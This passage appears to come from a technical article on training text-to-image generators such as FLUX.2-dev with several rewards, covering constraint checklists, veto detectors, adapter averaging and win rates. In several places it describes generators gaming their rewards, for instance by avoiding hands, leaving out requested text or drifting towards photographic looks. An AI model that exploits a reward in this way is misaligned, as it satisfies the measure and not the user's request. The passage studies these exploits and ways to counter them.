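Realism improved in every row. HPS and Grounding DINO had each lowered realism below the original generator's 0.547 when used alone, but realism now rose above that score. Consistency changed little. Aesthetic ratings fell most where HPS was one of the rewards, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

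This is good evidence that a small reward model that needs few resources can correct a fault the other rewards miss. But the ratings cover realism in general, and having people count malformed objects would test more directly whether the reward serves its purpose. ArtifactReward is also added to the total reward, so the generator can exploit it. For example, the generator might learn to avoid drawing hands, or to draw flaws that ArtifactReward doesn't detect.

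### Penalizing additions only when the prompt is strict

Ban and colleagues published the most complete recipe so far in October 2026. Its first stage uses three rewards:

- **Preference:** Qwen3.6-27B with an added scoring layer, trained on about 5 million votes from Arena's public website. Some runs use PickScore instead.
- **Faithfulness:** the fraction of questions passed on a dependency-aware checklist, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge.
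- **Constraints:** the fraction passed on a second checklist, which covers things that should be absent.

The constraint reward targets additions such as the solid wooden horse beside the steam toys. Not every addition should be penalized, so Gemini 3.1 Pro first sorts the prompts into strict, neutral and open. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict because it leaves little room for additions, and "Cat in red moccasins" is open. The reward applies only to strict prompts, which make up 31% of the training set. Each strict prompt gets a question about whether the picture is free of prominent details that the user didn't request.

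The cups and plate prompt would probably count as neutral because it doesn't exclude anything or specify a plain background, so a picture with five blue plates could still get the maximum score.

Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not strict to check Gemini's sorting. Their labels matched Gemini's on 89.5% of the prompts. But they disagreed with 20 of the 120 strict labels Gemini gave, so the reward sometimes penalizes harmless additions.

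Applying the constraint reward to every prompt lowered the trained FLUX.2-dev's win rate against the original model from 0.642 to 0.605, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. In one example, the background turned plain white. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the two win rates were closer, at 0.562 and 0.556.

### From rewards to a training update

The recipe normalizes each reward over the whole batch of 1,152 pictures, not within each prompt's group of 24. Preference scores that are nearly equal within a group therefore stay nearly equal, which avoids GDPO's problem with tiny gaps. The recipe then adds the normalized rewards with equal weights to get a total $R$ for each picture. It subtracts the group's average $R$ from each picture's $R$ and divides the result by the standard deviation of $R$ across the batch to get the advantage $A$.

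The training method, DiffusionNFT, needs no probabilities for the denoising steps. It adds noise to a finished picture and compares the network's old prediction, $v_{\text{old}}$, with the prediction that would restore that picture, $v_{\text{target}}$. With the settings that Ban and colleagues used, and considering one picture alone, the loss is lowest when the new prediction is

$$v = v_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{A}{5},\, -1,\, 1\right)\left(v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{old}}\right)$$

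A picture with an advantage of 1 moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards one that would restore that picture. A picture with an advantage of −1 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction, and an average picture leaves it unchanged.

### Detectors that cancel reward

After the first stage, the researchers inspected the pictures that had lost to the original generator's and built two detectors for the recurring faults. Both use the same Qwen3.6-27B judge:

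- **Garbled text:** The judge checks every picture for misspelled, meaningless or unintentionally repeated text.
- **Drift towards photographs:** The judge compares the picture with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, and decides which looks more photographic. This applies only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style.

Comparing two pictures in the second detector is useful because a single picture may not show whether its realism is excessive. Each pair goes to the judge in both orders, to reduce any bias towards the first or second picture.

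A detector acts as a veto on the preference reward. Let $z$ be the normalized preference reward, and let $v$ be 1 if any applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The reward used in training is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Suppose a picture with garbled text on a napkin has a preference reward of 1.4 and a faithfulness reward of 0.3. The veto reduces the preference reward to 0, so the total falls from 1.7 to 0.3. A preference reward of −0.6 would have stayed at −0.6. The detector adds no reward to a picture without garbled text.

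The alternative is to add the detector's output to the total as another reward. If 10% of the batch had garbled text, normalizing this output like the other rewards would give clean pictures +0.33 and garbled ones −3. A generator could then earn reward just for passing the detector's check, perhaps by leaving out text that the user requested.

The veto worked better than the added reward in the tests. With Gemini as the judge, the win rate was 0.635 with the veto and 0.526 with the added reward. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates were 0.567 and 0.473. But the researchers tested the added reward only at full weight. A penalty as large as −3 could overwhelm the other rewards, so a smaller weight might have narrowed the gap.

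The veto also leaves some faults unpenalized. Garbled text doesn't lower the reward of a picture whose preference reward is already negative, and it lowers a reward of 0.1 only slightly. A vetoed picture can still have a positive advantage if the rest of its group scored worse. More fundamentally, the detectors block only exploits that someone has already seen. For example, neither detector would catch a generator that learned to draw napkins that pass for plates.

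### Averaging two trained generators

Both stages leave the original network fixed and train a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter. If $\Delta_1$ is the change to the network from the first stage and $\Delta_2$ the change from the run with detectors, the final generator uses

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_2$$

This needs no further training. It could help because the two runs often fail on different prompts. Of 1,000 validation prompts, the first run clearly lost to the original generator on 204 and the second on 234, but both lost on only 92.

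The averaged generator won 56% of comparisons on the prompts where only the first generator had lost, and 40% where only the second had lost. Some of this recovery would happen with any new generator, because the judge's verdicts are partly random and these prompts were chosen because a generator had lost on them. A better control is to average two checkpoints (saved versions of a generator) from the same run. With Gemini as the judge, this control scored 0.644, compared with 0.660 for averaging generators from two different runs. That gap could be chance, but it was wider when PickScore replaced the new preference reward, at 0.561 against 0.626.

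### Win rates and live ratings

The table gives win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev. The first two columns use the validation prompts, and the last uses 791 prompts from a separate benchmark:

| Training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness alone | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.336 |
| Preference alone | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.527 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.556 |
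| First stage, with constraints for strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Second stage, with detectors | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| Average of the two stages | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.601 |

The largest and most consistent gain comes from combining preference with faithfulness. The constraint reward adds 5.3 points on the validation prompts with Gemini as the judge, but less than one point in each of the other columns. The detectors alone don't clearly raise the win rate. They may still have reduced garbled pictures, since the second stage won more often because of clean text (9% of wins, compared with 3%). Counting garbled pictures before and after would have tested this directly.

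Gemini's figures on the validation prompts are probably a little too high, because the researchers compared five checkpoints from each run on these prompts and reported the best. With a standard error of about 1.3 points, picking the best of five equally good checkpoints could raise the reported score by up to about 1.5 points on average. The separate prompts avoid this problem because they weren't used to choose checkpoints, and the averaged generator still came first on them.

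Each result also comes from a single random seed, so differences between runs may partly reflect chance in training. Ban and colleagues give 95% intervals, such as 0.617 to 0.666 for the first stage, but these cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Nobody audited the checklist questions, so decomposer errors could have affected every run that used them.

Live ratings from blind votes on Arena's public website are the strongest evidence that people noticed an improvement. The original FLUX.2-dev was rated 1132.8 ± 14 and the averaged generator 1202.1 ± 13. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of votes, or roughly 57% to 62% given the margins of error. The averaged generator's 12-point lead over the first stage alone (1190.3) is within the margin of error, so the votes do not establish that averaging helped.

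Ideogram 4 gained less, rising from 1204 ± 4 to 1223.5 ± 13 after the first stage. That was the highest rating of any open generator on September 4, 2026, though Google's Nano Banana 2 was rated 1261. The researchers saw no clear exploits in the trained Ideogram 4, so they built no detectors for it.

These ratings measure overall preference rather than faithfulness to the prompt, so they don't show how many more plates and cups the trained generator gets right. Arena also supplied the training prompts and the votes used to train the preference reward, so the test favours a generator trained to suit Arena's voters. That is reasonable for a generator meant for those users.

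### Drift penalties and early stopping

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists early stopping and drift penalties as the two usual remedies for reward hacking, and notes that statistical evidence for either was lacking at the time. These remedies limit how far a generator can exploit a reward, but they don't correct the reward itself.

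The more recent runs suggest that a drift penalty is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium lost about 14% of its faithfulness when trained on HPSv3, even with a penalty. FLUX.1-dev improved on both faithfulness and PickScore without one. The generators and rewards differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the penalty's effect. CoMat's discriminator is a narrower restraint, because it penalizes only pictures that look unlike the original generator's.

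Early stopping works only if training improves the generator before making it worse. Ban and colleagues in effect stopped every run early by choosing its best checkpoint, yet preference alone reached only 0.507. When they trained on PickScore alone, the generator already lost to the original at the first checkpoint they tested. Stopping early would have limited the damage, but only a different reward could have produced an improvement. Deciding when to stop also requires a test that the reward hasn't influenced, because the reward itself keeps rising.

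### Moving pictures towards a Pareto frontier

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing weights for the rewards. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of pictures that no other picture dominates.

The researchers argue that pushing every prompt towards the same high score encourages exploits, because some prompts can't reach that score without them. Their method therefore makes 50 pictures for each prompt before training and uses that prompt's own frontier as the target. Suppose the frontier contains pictures with content and looks scores of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.8), and training produces pictures at (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.4). A calculation called optimal transport matches new pictures to targets to minimize the total squared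 distance. It matches (0.6, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.8), for a total of 0.33, because the other pairing would total 0.43. Training then follows the rewards' gradients to reduce these distances.

The method starts with four rewards: CLIP, HPS, and the separate content and looks scores from the group's earlier work. GPT-4o regularly checks the images for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, a program removes the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Only the content and looks scores remained, and the generator then trained on these two with a frontier it could keep improving.

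On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 48.0% of the method's pictures scored higher than the original generator's on both surviving rewards, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative. Only 17.1% scored higher on all four rewards, compared with 13.7% for the best alternative. Ten annotators preferred the method's pictures in 76% of comparisons with the original generator, and in 61% to 80% of comparisons with each of the six alternative training methods. The 61% was against training on the looks score alone, so much of the advantage may come from that one reward.

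None of these rewards is a checklist, and using one would create two problems. First, the method needs a gradient, which yes/no answers do not provide, so developers would have to use the judge's probabilities or train a second network, as LaSRO does. Second, the frontier can include pictures that do not match the prompt. If the most beautiful of the 50 pictures has no plate, it stays on the frontier and becomes a target because no other picture beats it on looks. A developer could prevent this by removing pictures with missing objects before calculating the frontier, but the result would then depend on the judge's answer to "is there a plate?".
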